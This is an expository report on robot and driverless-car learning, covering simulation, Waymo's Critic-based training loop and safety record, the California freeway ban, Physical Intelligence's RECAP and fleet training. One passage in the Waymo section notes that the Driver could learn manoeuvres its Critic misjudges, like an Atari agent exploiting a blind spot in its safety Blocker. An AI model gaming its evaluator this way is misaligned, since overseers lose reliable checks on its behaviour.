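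Physical contact is the main reason to doubt that simulators will work as well for handling objects as they do for driving. In *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, O'Shei (2026) warns that a policy trained in simulation adapts to the simulator's assumptions instead of the friction, looseness and sensor noise of a real machine. Driving largely avoids this problem because Gigaflow only has to detect that two cars have touched, not calculate what happens next. A robot that inserts plugs or packs bags does its task through contact, so its simulator has to calculate what happens after objects touch.

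The analogy with language models is weakest here because a simulated cable only approximates a real one. A program that checks a mathematical answer applies the same rules during training as in use.

Reinforcement learning can also take place on a real robot. HIL-SERL learned to insert a memory card, among other tasks, through a few hours of real-world practice with a person helping. At two hours per task, 1,000 tasks would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's working time, which a large company could afford. But each policy learned only one task, in scenes that hardly varied. A robot for general use would have to practise each task with many objects in many rooms, and a simulator can supply that variety cheaply.

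Vedder's case therefore depends on whether building an accurate enough simulation of a task takes less work than practising it. It probably does for walking or moving rigid boxes. The simulator for the packing job in Erlangen would have to reproduce how a plastic bag folds around a loose cable, and an error there could teach the robot a grasp that fails on the real bag.

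## Improving a driverless fleet: Waymo

Waymo's taxis share the road with people every day, so the company can learn from real driving as well as simulation. But nobody sits behind the wheel to take over when the policy makes a mistake. Waymo therefore needs another way to detect bad driving and a way to test improvements off the road.

### Why copying human drivers was not enough

An obvious way to train a driverless car is to have it copy a large amount of good human driving. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), most of them at Waymo, tested how well this works in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments.

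Good drivers rarely get into danger, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to get out of it. Imitation also doesn't teach a policy which errors matter, because a 20 cm deviation from the human's path counts the same on an empty street as next to a pedestrian. In one test scene, a policy trained only by imitation hit a person getting out of a double-parked car, while a policy that also learned from a safety reward left enough room.

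That second policy maximised a sum of two terms:

expected return + λ × average log-probability of the human drivers' actions.

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator. The second is behaviour cloning, weighted by λ. Both terms guide the policy in situations the recordings cover, but only the reward guides it in other situations.

Because the recordings show normal driving, the reward could be simple. It is zero when the car is at least a metre from other vehicles and a metre inside the edge of the road, and it falls steadily as the car gets closer to either. Passing a van at a distance of 0.4 metres lowers the reward by 0.6 points per step. This gradual penalty produced fewer failures than a flat −1 for each collision or departure from the road.

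Most driving is uneventful, so the researchers also selected hard scenes. They trained a classifier to predict whether a segment would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove it again in simulation. About 86,000 segments with human labels were enough to train it. They then used it to score 4 million other segments and trained policies on the hardest 10%. The table shows how often these policies hit something or left the road.

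| Method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in the general test set | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. It had no advantage in the general test set, which came from a different period and so isn't directly comparable with the hard scenes. It also covered less distance, because nothing in the reward encouraged progress. Adding a small reward for progress corrected much of this without a large increase in failures.

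Choosing which scenes to train on made about as much difference as changing the training method. Plain cloning failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenes when trained on all the recordings and 5.79% when trained on the hardest tenth. Training on only the hardest 1% brought the failure rate back up to 7.66%, because an imitator also needs plenty of ordinary driving to learn from.

The other road users in this simulator followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. Lu and colleagues examined 40 of the combined policy's failures. In 15 of them, another road user ran into the car after it departed from the recorded drive. Some of these failures reflect the simulator's limitations more than the policy's. As a next step, the researchers proposed simulating traffic that reacts to the car.

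### Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo now trains with reactive traffic, according to two accounts it has published. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes three models. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates the surroundings it trains in, and the Critic evaluates the driving. All three are adapted from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. They are too big to run in a car or to process hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo uses them to train smaller, faster versions.

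The Driver has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines the signals from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The slow part is a vision-language model for unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the lane next to it may be physically clear, but the slow part can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

Waymo trains the Driver by reinforcement learning in the Simulator, with rewards and penalties for what it does. The Driver tries unfamiliar actions there, where a bad one results only in a low score. Passengers ride with a version that Waymo has already trained, tested and approved. The cooling controller BCOOLER, by contrast, tried about 14 exploratory actions a day in occupied buildings.

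### One bad manoeuvre, from the road to the next release

Practice in simulation is most useful if it covers the situations that the cars actually handle badly. Suppose a taxi pulls out around a double-parked van and forces an oncoming cyclist to brake. Nobody is hurt, and there is no safety driver whose takeover would mark the mistake. The December account and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, together describe what should happen next:

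1. The Critic goes through the driving logs and flags the manoeuvre. Complaints from riders or residents can also draw attention to it.
2. Waymo extracts the relevant data, and automatic labelling software sorts it into a category, such as passing a stopped vehicle with oncoming traffic.
3. Waymo generates a better alternative for the same scene. Here the taxi might wait behind the van until the cyclist has passed.
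4. The Driver trains again, with this alternative added to its data.
5. The retrained Driver faces the scene in closed-loop simulation, where the cyclist responds to the car, and the Critic checks that the problem has gone.
6. A safety review decides whether the new version is free of unreasonable risk. It combines several kinds of test results with expert judgement.
7. If the version passes, Waymo releases it to the fleet.

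The generated alternative serves the same purpose as a safety driver's correction, without late or nervous takeovers. The recording also shows how the manoeuvre ended, which would be unknown if a driver had taken over.

People could not do the Critic's job at this scale. If the fleet drives 3 million miles a week at an average of 15 mph, that is 200,000 hours of driving, and watching all of it would take 5,000 people working full time. The Critic narrows these hours down so engineers can concentrate on the most complicated cases.

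The cycle therefore starts only if the Critic flags the way the taxi passed the cyclist, or if someone complains. Because the Critic also helps to train the Driver, the Driver could learn manoeuvres that the Critic wrongly scores as good, much as the Atari player in Road Runner found a position that its Blocker failed to classify as dangerous.

Waymo says that without a strong Critic, the Driver "risks 'grading its own homework.'" But the Critic and the Driver come from the same foundation model, so they may miss some of the same problems. Neither account reports how much bad driving the Critic misses, how often a fix fails, or how long the cycle takes.

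### Checking every path on board

A new release will still make mistakes, so each car has a safety filter, which Waymo calls the validation layer, separate from the model that plans the path. The layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it, and blocks any path that exceeds physical limits, breaks traffic laws, or risks a collision.

For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second that has to stop within 10 metres must slow down by 15²/(2 × 10) = 11.25 metres per second every second. Ordinary tyres don't grip well enough for that even on a dry road, so this kind of check would reject a plan that relied on it.

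The layer is partly learned, and Waymo says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Waymo doesn't explain what the car does after the layer rejects a path, or how often this happens.

The layer's independence probably has limits too. According to the December account, the foundation model supplies both a list of the objects around the car and signals for validating paths. A filter that relies on this information can catch a bad plan, but it may miss one that results from misreading the scene. For example, a car may be able to drive into a lane closed for roadworks without hitting anything, so the layer has to know that the lane is closed to block that path.

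### Practising for events the fleet has never met

The cycle that begins with the Critic can start only from events that have happened to a Waymo car. To simulate other events, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos, which show many things a taxi fleet may never record. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road and a flooded street.

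Engineers can control a scene by changing what the car does, rearranging the road and the other road users, or describing the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. For example, they can change the car's actions to test whether a taxi that gave way could safely have kept going. Waymo says that because its model generates views the cameras never recorded, it stays realistic even far from the recorded route, where comma.ai's redrawn images became too distorted. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene with lidar, so engineers can use other people's recordings of rare events.

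It is hard to know whether a generated scene is accurate. A video may show how an elephant looks, but it contains no lidar measurements, so the model has to infer them. The elephant's reaction to an approaching car is even harder to verify. If the simulated elephant always moves aside, the Driver may learn to keep going.

The Axios article *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* quotes two critics. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says that only testing can show whether a world model is good enough, and that companies don't test enough. She objects most strongly to using simulated data to both build and validate these models. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of AI in physical machines, asks where the "ground truth" is.

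Waymo answered by citing its safety record over 127 million miles and internal benchmarks that it says show the highest realism so far. The safety record is weak evidence on this point because the fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles when Waymo announced the World Model, so the 127 million mostly or entirely reflect earlier methods. The benchmarks might settle the matter, but Waymo hasn't published them. Its announcement shows many generated scenes but gives no measure of their accuracy.

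Waymo's competitor Waabi does publish a figure, reporting 99.7% realism based on how its system drives in matched real and simulated tests. This is also a company's assessment of its own product, but it rightly measures whether the policy behaves the same way in both. Matched tests are possible for a lane closure or a stalled truck but very hard to arrange for a tornado.

### How safe the cars have been

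Waymo's cars have performed well on the road, even if its simulator has faults. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffers a serious injury or dies | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
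| Someone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These counts include every crash of the given kind that involved a Waymo, regardless of who caused it. The first row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the size of the reduction is uncertain, but even a cautious estimate is roughly 85% or more.

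The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo adjusts them to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied this method to the first 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, but they too worked for Waymo.

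The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report far more minor bumps than ordinary drivers do, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Their injury-crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

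The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. IIHS also criticised the federal reporting system as inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. The system requires companies to report crashes but not miles, so researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rate only because the company volunteers its mileage, and they can't do the same for its competitors.

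*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in Understanding AI, examines 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo was at fault, it had almost always been too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

Some critics accept the figures but question the comparison. Streetsblog SF (2026) argues that human drivers set far too low a standard. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car can beat it comfortably and still do worse than an alert driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for alert drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

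Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to pre-mapped city roads and the rarity of catastrophic crashes. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to show a difference in deaths alone. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company says it has too few miles. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human crash rates for freeways so that Waymo could make that comparison later. Waymo's cars had problems on freeways before the company made the comparison.

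### California closes the freeways to driverless Waymos

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger's post saying that his taxi had gone through cones, swerved around large trucks and driven away from the police. Waymo stopped its freeway service that month. In June it filed a recall report with federal regulators describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars had entered closed work zones, and it updated the software to handle construction and emergency closures better. The cars began returning to freeways on 29 July.

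The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the order became public six days later. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a department statement that these operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said it acted because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the incidents in May. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)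 reports that the order covers both Waymo's passenger service and its driverless testing.

Waymo said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service and stressed that the Burlingame incident had caused no collisions or injuries. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company also stopped carrying passengers on freeways outside California to "evaluate our performance". The pause affects all five areas where it had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Motor1), but that description is hard to reconcile with its own recall report.

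Waymo's taxis still operate on ordinary streets, and the company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants evidence that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not set a date for a decision, and Waymo does not appear to have announced a return to freeways by early December.

### Rare situations after 200 million miles

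Waymo had already encountered lane closures, recorded its failures and released a fix, but its cars failed again about three months after they returned to the freeways. More driving can reveal a weakness without showing how to fix it. The new training may have worked only for closures that resembled the earlier ones, or the simulated tests may have been easier than real closures. Waymo hasn't said which part of its system was at fault, and the incidents alone don't show whether it was the Critic, the training, the simulator or the validation layer.

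Such weaknesses are harder to dismiss as rare in a fleet this large. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months it examined. At that rate, the fleet would meet a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about every three weeks. Its cars also run the same software, so their mistakes are not independent. Three Waymos went into the same closure, whereas a human driver may read a row of cones correctly even after the previous driver misread it.

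All of this is consistent with the safety record, which counts crashes. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anything adds miles to that record but no crashes. The workers were still in danger, so a low crash rate could not resolve the DMV's concern. Data on incursions and other near misses would be more useful here, but the public comparisons don't include any.

The incidents also don't show that Waymos are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. Human drivers enter work zones too, but the public comparison doesn't include how often they do so or how many closures Waymos handled correctly. The DMV acted on a pattern of failures near workers and didn't need to know how it compared with human driving.

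Proving that the next fix works will take many closures. By the rule of three, 300 correct passes in a row, each at a separate closure, would show a failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 would show one below about 0.1%. While the restriction lasts, Waymo can collect these passes in California only in simulation or with a specialist at the wheel. Simulated passes count only if the cones, trucks and workers are realistic enough.

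## Robots that learn from their own attempts: Physical Intelligence's RECAP

A robot that folds laundry can practise its real task much more freely than a driverless car, because a failed attempt usually does no more harm than crumpling a shirt. The harder problem is telling which parts of an attempt are worth repeating and which caused trouble. A robot trained to copy its own recordings would also learn its mistakes.

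Physical Intelligence, which also made the VLA that the Siemens team adapted in Erlangen, introduced RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies") in November 2025. RECAP is a method for training robots on their own attempts, and the model trained with it is π∗0.6. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) presented the paper, *π∗0.6*, at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July.

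RECAP starts from a VLA that has learned from demonstrations and can often complete a task, but not reliably or quickly. Operator corrections work well for obvious mistakes, such as a dropped cup, but taking over disrupts the robot's work, and an operator can hardly improve a movement whose only fault is being half a second too slow.

### The training loop

Before any practice, the company trains the policy and a value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. It then trains the policy further on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. After that, the loop begins:

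1. The robots attempt the task. In some episodes they work alone, and in others an operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong, as in human-gated DAgger.
2. People label each episode as a success or a failure.
3. The value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
4. The system uses the value function to label each recorded action as positive or negative. Human corrections always count as positive.
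5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input.
6. The robots run the new policy with the label fixed at "positive", and the loop repeats.

Each round starts from the general pre-trained models rather than the previous round's versions, because the company found that this helped avoid drift.

### From one verdict to a label for every action

A person gives only one verdict per episode, but an episode can contain thousands of actions. RECAP uses the same reward for every task:

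- 0 at the last step if the episode succeeds
- a large penalty at the last step if it fails
- −1 at every other step

Rewards are not discounted, so the return from any point in a successful episode is minus the number of steps left. The robots take 50 steps per second, so the return one minute before the end is about −3,000. The reward therefore favours speed as well as success.

The value function is a separate, smaller vision-language network that predicts this return from the camera images and the instruction. It rescales returns to between −1 and 0, using the task's longest episode, and divides that range into 201 bins. It outputs a probability for each bin, and the estimated value is the average weighted by these probabilities. When success is uncertain, it might assign 70% probability to −0.15, meaning a quick finish, and 30% to −1, meaning failure. The estimate is then 0.7 × (−0.15)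 + 0.3 × (−1) ≈ −0.41.

The network trains on the returns that followed in the recordings. It never estimates the value of an untried action, so it avoids the overestimates that many offline methods produce. However, it estimates how well past behaviour, a mixture of people and older policies, would do from a given position, and a better policy might achieve much more from there. Physical Intelligence accepted this limitation because the simpler estimate proved highly reliable.

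During practice, the advantage of an action comes from comparing predictions one second apart:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + value after 50 steps − value now.

The company's example of a delayed mistake is a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle and later struggles to insert it. For illustration, if the value function predicts just before the grasp that 6,000 steps remain, the value is −6,000, measured in steps instead of on the rescaled range.

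- **Straight grasp.** One second later, the prediction is 5,900 steps. The advantage is −50 − 5,900 + 6,000 = +50, because the robot has gained a second on what the value function expected.
- **Tilted grasp.** In earlier recordings, tilted grasps led to slow insertions and failures, so the value falls to −7,500. The advantage is −50 − 7,500 + 6,000 = −1,550.

The tilted grasp gets a negative label even though nothing has visibly failed yet. When the robot later fumbles at the machine, the value is already low, so a push that goes as well as expected with a tilted grasp has an advantage near zero. This works only if the cameras show the tilt. If the gripper hides it, the value will not drop until the insertion goes wrong, and an action during the insertion will get the negative label instead of the grasp.

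An action counts as positive only if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the company sets separately for each task. In pre-training, it chose thresholds that made about 30% of the demonstration data positive. During practice, about 40% of the robots' attempts usually counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the policy already succeeded often but worked slowly, so the company raised the threshold until about 10% of the data qualified.

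Setting the threshold this way keeps the labels informative when failures become rare. Even if every attempt succeeds, some actions save more time than others, so the labels can still distinguish the best tenth. But the policy then learns mainly to be faster. A fault that ruins one attempt in 1,000 would probably not appear in a round of 300.

### Why asking for a good action produces one

The label enters the policy as a short piece of text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before the actions it has to predict. The policy thus learns what actions usually follow each label. By Bayes' rule,

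P(action | positive) = P(action) × P(positive | action) / P(positive).

For example, a policy might grasp the portafilter straight 40% of the time and tilted 60% of the time. If 80% of the straight grasps and 10% of the tilted ones are labeled positive, the share of all grasps labeled positive is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. Straight grasps make up 0.32/0.38, or 84%, of the positively labeled grasps. A policy that has learned this pattern will grasp straight 84% of the time when its input specifies a positive advantage, up from 40%.

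The label is missing from a random 30% of the training examples, so the model also learns the ordinary mixture of actions. The robot can then exaggerate the difference between the two:

new policy ∝ P(action) × [P(action | positive) / P(action)]^β.

With β = 1, this is the same as asking for a positive action. With β = 2, the share of straight grasps in the example rises to 98%. High values of β can push movements to the edge of what the model has learned and make them too aggressive. The company therefore relied mainly on the threshold and used moderate values of β, such as 1.5 to 2.5, where they helped.

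In theory, the resulting policy performs at least as well as the mixture of people and older policies that produced the data. This guarantee assumes that the advantage estimates are correct and that the network fits the data perfectly, and neither assumption holds exactly for a real robot.

Failed attempts help train the value function to recognise a grasp that will fail. They also contain good actions, since a robot may fold a shirt well and then drop it on the way to the stack. Even the bad actions add to the variety of situations the policy trains on, and the negative label separates them from the behaviour the robot should repeat.

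The label cannot supply an action that the policy never takes, such as the regrasp missing from Wagenmaker and colleagues' clones. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding contest, describes all methods of this kind as only shifting probability towards good actions the policy already produces. The entrant found them good for completing a fold cleanly on the first try but looked to other methods for rescuing a ruined one.

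### Espresso, laundry and cardboard boxes

The company tested RECAP on a pair of six-jointed arms with simple grippers and three cameras. The main measure was *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour, which rises if the robot fails less often or works faster. A robot that takes three minutes per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time completes 12 tasks an hour. If it took two minutes and succeeded 90% of the time, it would complete 27.

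The table compares the final policy with the policy as it was just before practice. This is the fairest baseline because it had the same pre-training and had also learned from demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Time limit | Practice episodes | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 without corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput up by about 50%; success above 90% |
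| Fold varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success still below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
| Assemble, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | 600 without corrections, 360 with, in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled; success around 90% for folding and labelling |

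The final policy also beat π0.6, the company's model trained only by imitation, on every task. However, box assembly became slower after the first round of practice and improved only after the second. In most of the remaining failures on that task, the robot ran out of time.

The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence for learning from experience, because the robots improved without any human corrections. In the espresso task, an operator helped in about half of the practice episodes. The experiments did not test a version that only copied those corrections, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the value function and how much from the additional human examples.

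Physical Intelligence also tested whether RECAP could remove one specific fault. The robot had to fold a single orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. The company describes this as learning without any intervention data, but the paper's appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test. The result is good evidence that RECAP can remove a known fault in a fixed setting, but weaker evidence that practice alone was enough.

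The company also ran its policies for long stretches. According to the paper, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, though in its blog post the company describes the day as lasting from 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, or 18 hours. In other runs, the robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and, in a factory, built 59 boxes for packaging chocolates.

These runs show that the policies can work for hours, which short laboratory trials can't establish. They are weaker evidence of reliability because the company doesn't report how many failures occurred. Even if all 59 boxes were perfect, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

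### Other ways to learn from the same attempts

To check whether the label itself mattered, the company gave the same T-shirt data to two other methods.

*Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) also trains the policy to copy recorded actions, but it gives each one a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage:

weight = e^(advantage/β).

An action with an advantage of β gets a weight of 2.7, and one with −β gets 0.37, about a seventh as much. Poor actions therefore contribute little to training, so the policy learns from less of the data. In the test, AWR achieved a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy.

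PPO, one of the algorithms in the Safety Gym tests, directly raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Like a diffusion policy, π∗0.6 doesn't give an exact probability for the movements it generates, so the company had to use an approximation. PPO also normally learns from fresh attempts, but here it had to learn from stored ones. Training was stable only with a very tight limit on how far each update could move the policy, and the policy improved little.

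RECAP had by far the highest throughput, while both alternatives did little or no better than the policy from before practice. The data slightly favoured the alternatives, because some of it came from policies that RECAP had already improved. However, the comparison covered only one task, the company implemented all three methods itself, and AWR started from a version of the model pre-trained without advantage labels. The comparison supports using RECAP for stored robot data, but it provides little evidence about PPO in a simulator, where new attempts are very easy to generate.

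The methods can also work together. The contest entry described in *Learning to Fold* used AWR to train more often on the best moments and a RECAP-style label to request good actions, and it won the online round.

### What the loop still needs

People remain involved at every stage, judging the episodes, correcting mistakes and preparing each new attempt, for instance by laying out another shirt. Practice also takes time. If each of the 960 episodes in one round of box assembly lasted the full ten minutes, the round would occupy three robots for about 53 hours each.

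Operators find it harder to correct the robot as it improves. On the T-shirt task, the expert operators struggled to offer useful corrections once the policy approached their speed. RECAP also counts every correction as positive, which assumes that operators always act well. That assumption can fail, as in Ren and colleagues' driving data, which includes late and nervous takeovers. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) nevertheless keeps the rule in its system for humanoid robots in shops. The system uses RECAP's labels but looks ahead 25 steps instead of 50.

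Physical Intelligence calls its approach to exploration "relatively naïve". The robot mostly takes the actions it already rates as best, and new behaviour comes from randomness in the policy or from an operator. This approach may be enough when the initial policy is reasonable, but it gives the robot no systematic way to find a better technique. *ExToken* (2026) is one later attempt at more structured exploration for VLAs.

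Ordinary attempts also contain few severe failures. *RePO-VLA* (2026) deliberately puts the robot into bad situations, such as a slipping object, then records how to recover. The paper compares this method with an open-source reproduction of RECAP's training step, because official code was not available at the time of submission. It treats the two sources of data as complementary and does not claim that either method is better overall.

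Because the robot learns in batches, it can repeat a mistake all day and improve only after the next round of training. Batches also give engineers more time to test a new policy before installing it than they would have if the policy changed after every attempt.

RECAP has no formal safety constraint. Its reward has no separate penalty for harm, so spilling coffee and striking someone's hand would both count as failures. The value function can discourage a dangerous action after similar ones have ended badly, but nothing in the method checks an action before the arm carries it out. Operators can prevent some accidents while watching. That level of protection may be acceptable for small arms folding clothes, but it would not be for the autonomous wheel loader that one of Physical Intelligence's partners now runs on the company's models.

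### Faster practice and one model for many tasks

Physical Intelligence has since addressed two of RECAP's drawbacks: the large batches and the need for a separate policy for each task.

Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, focus on the few seconds of a task that require the most precision, such as fitting a screwdriver onto a tiny screw. They freeze the VLA and add a small actor and critic, the same pairing Wayve's first car used. Here the actor adjusts the movements the VLA proposes. Both networks receive the "RL token", a short list of numbers that summarises the VLA's internal representation of the scene.

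Training keeps the actor close to the VLA's proposal, so exploration stays near behaviour that already makes sense. Hiding the proposal during some of the training prevents the actor from merely copying it. Because the networks are small, the robot can update them hundreds of times per second and change its behaviour after each attempt.

On the screw task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives more detail on plugging in an Ethernet cable. Training took two hours, but only 15 minutes of that was robot movement; the rest was resets and other overhead. Afterwards, the median attempt took 66 steps, or 1.3 seconds, compared with 146 steps for people steering the robot and 228 for the original VLA. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the data. A person still had to label every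 episode as a success or failure.

RECAP produced a specialist for each task. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) used the specialists' practice data to help train a single general model. They described each episode by its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot was making a mistake at a given moment. At run time, they prompt the model for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed typical of the fastest 15% or so of episodes. This extends the idea behind "Advantage: positive", although people, rather than a value function, supply the quality and mistake labels.

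The general model matched the RECAP specialists on all their tasks and had higher throughput in varied laundry and box building. A version trained without the robots' autonomous episodes did worse on every task, and so did one trained without the descriptions. This is strong evidence that a model can use mixed-quality experience if the training data records how good each part was. But the experiment removed all autonomous episodes at once, so it can't separate the contribution of RECAP's practice from that of other test runs. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents the result as a way to distil what the specialists learned, so some robot still has to practise first.

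Physical Intelligence's published results from customers' sites come mostly from models trained by imitation. Weave, which folds laundry for a San Francisco laundromat, used a version of π0.6 trained on demonstrations. The company reported in February 2026 that adding Weave's own data to the pre-training halved interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. These figures show the value of data from real use, but they do not measure RECAP's effect.

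In October, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other robot makers through an online service. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how customers improve a policy by collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it on the robot and using its failures to decide what to record next. Almond, a company that builds two-armed robots, spent four days on this process and got its robot to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly.

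## Learning across a robot fleet: from waste sorting to 96 robots

A single robot needs days to collect enough attempts for one round of practice, but a fleet that shares one policy can collect them much faster. In a recent experiment, 96 robots completed 24 attempts a minute. At that rate, they would take 40 minutes to complete 960 attempts, the number in one round of RECAP's box-assembly practice. A fleet's experience is also more varied, because no two robots or workstations are exactly alike.

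### Google's grasping and sorting robots

An influential early example is Google's QT-Opt, which Kalashnikov and colleagues introduced in 2018. Seven robot arms practised picking objects out of bins, making about 580,000 grasps over four months, and a central computer trained one value function on all the grasps. To choose a movement, the system scores a batch of random candidates with the value function, then draws a second batch close to the best few.

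An untrained policy would rarely have picked anything up, so a simple scripted policy collected the first data. It succeeded in 15% to 30% of attempts, which was enough for the value function to start learning. The learned policy took over data collection once it did better than the script. After training on the stored grasps alone, it picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. Training on a further 28,000 grasps, collected with the current policy, raised this to 96%. These grasps added only 5% to the data but removed about two-thirds of the failures, probably because they contained the policy's own remaining mistakes.

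Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep RL at Scale*, tested a successor to this method outside the laboratory. Their 23 wheeled robots visited waste stations in three Google office buildings and moved misplaced items between the recycling, compost and landfill bins. Scripted behaviour again supplied the first attempts, few of which succeeded. The team then trained the policy in simulation, where a second network made the images look more realistic. Next, the robots made about 540,000 attempts at practice stations, which the team called robot classrooms and could fill with rubbish as often as it liked. Finally, they made about 32,500 attempts at bins that office workers had filled.

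Real use therefore supplied only about 6% of the physical attempts. An office produces a limited amount of rubbish each day, but some of it is items nobody would think of putting in a practice bin. After two years and 9,527 hours of robot experience, the system sorted about 84% of objects correctly in classroom tests based on what the robots had found in the offices. In the offices, it reduced contamination of the bins by 40% to 50% by weight.

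### SOP: new policies during the working day

Google's robots learned a single skill, largely from scratch. More recent fleets start with a VLA that can already do many tasks, though not reliably. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes scalable online post-training, a system for improving such a model while the robots work. Its robots come from the Chinese company AgiBot.

Each robot runs the latest policy and uploads every episode when it ends. A person can take over when something goes wrong, and the upload includes the correction. A central learner continually trains the policy on new episodes and older demonstrations, and new versions reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. The robots switch versions only between episodes, so no recording mixes two versions of the policy.

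SOP works with different learning methods, and the team tested it with RECAP and with human-gated DAgger, which learns by imitating people's corrections. With ten robots and three hours of training, the DAgger version produced a single policy that succeeded 94% of the time at restocking shop shelves, 96% at folding laundry and 98% at assembling boxes. RECAP did worse, especially at restocking, where the value function had to cover hundreds of different products.

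Pan and colleagues also compared fresh experience with additional demonstrations, starting from a model trained on half of their 160 hours of robot data. Adding 80 hours of human demonstrations raised its success rate at restocking from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%.

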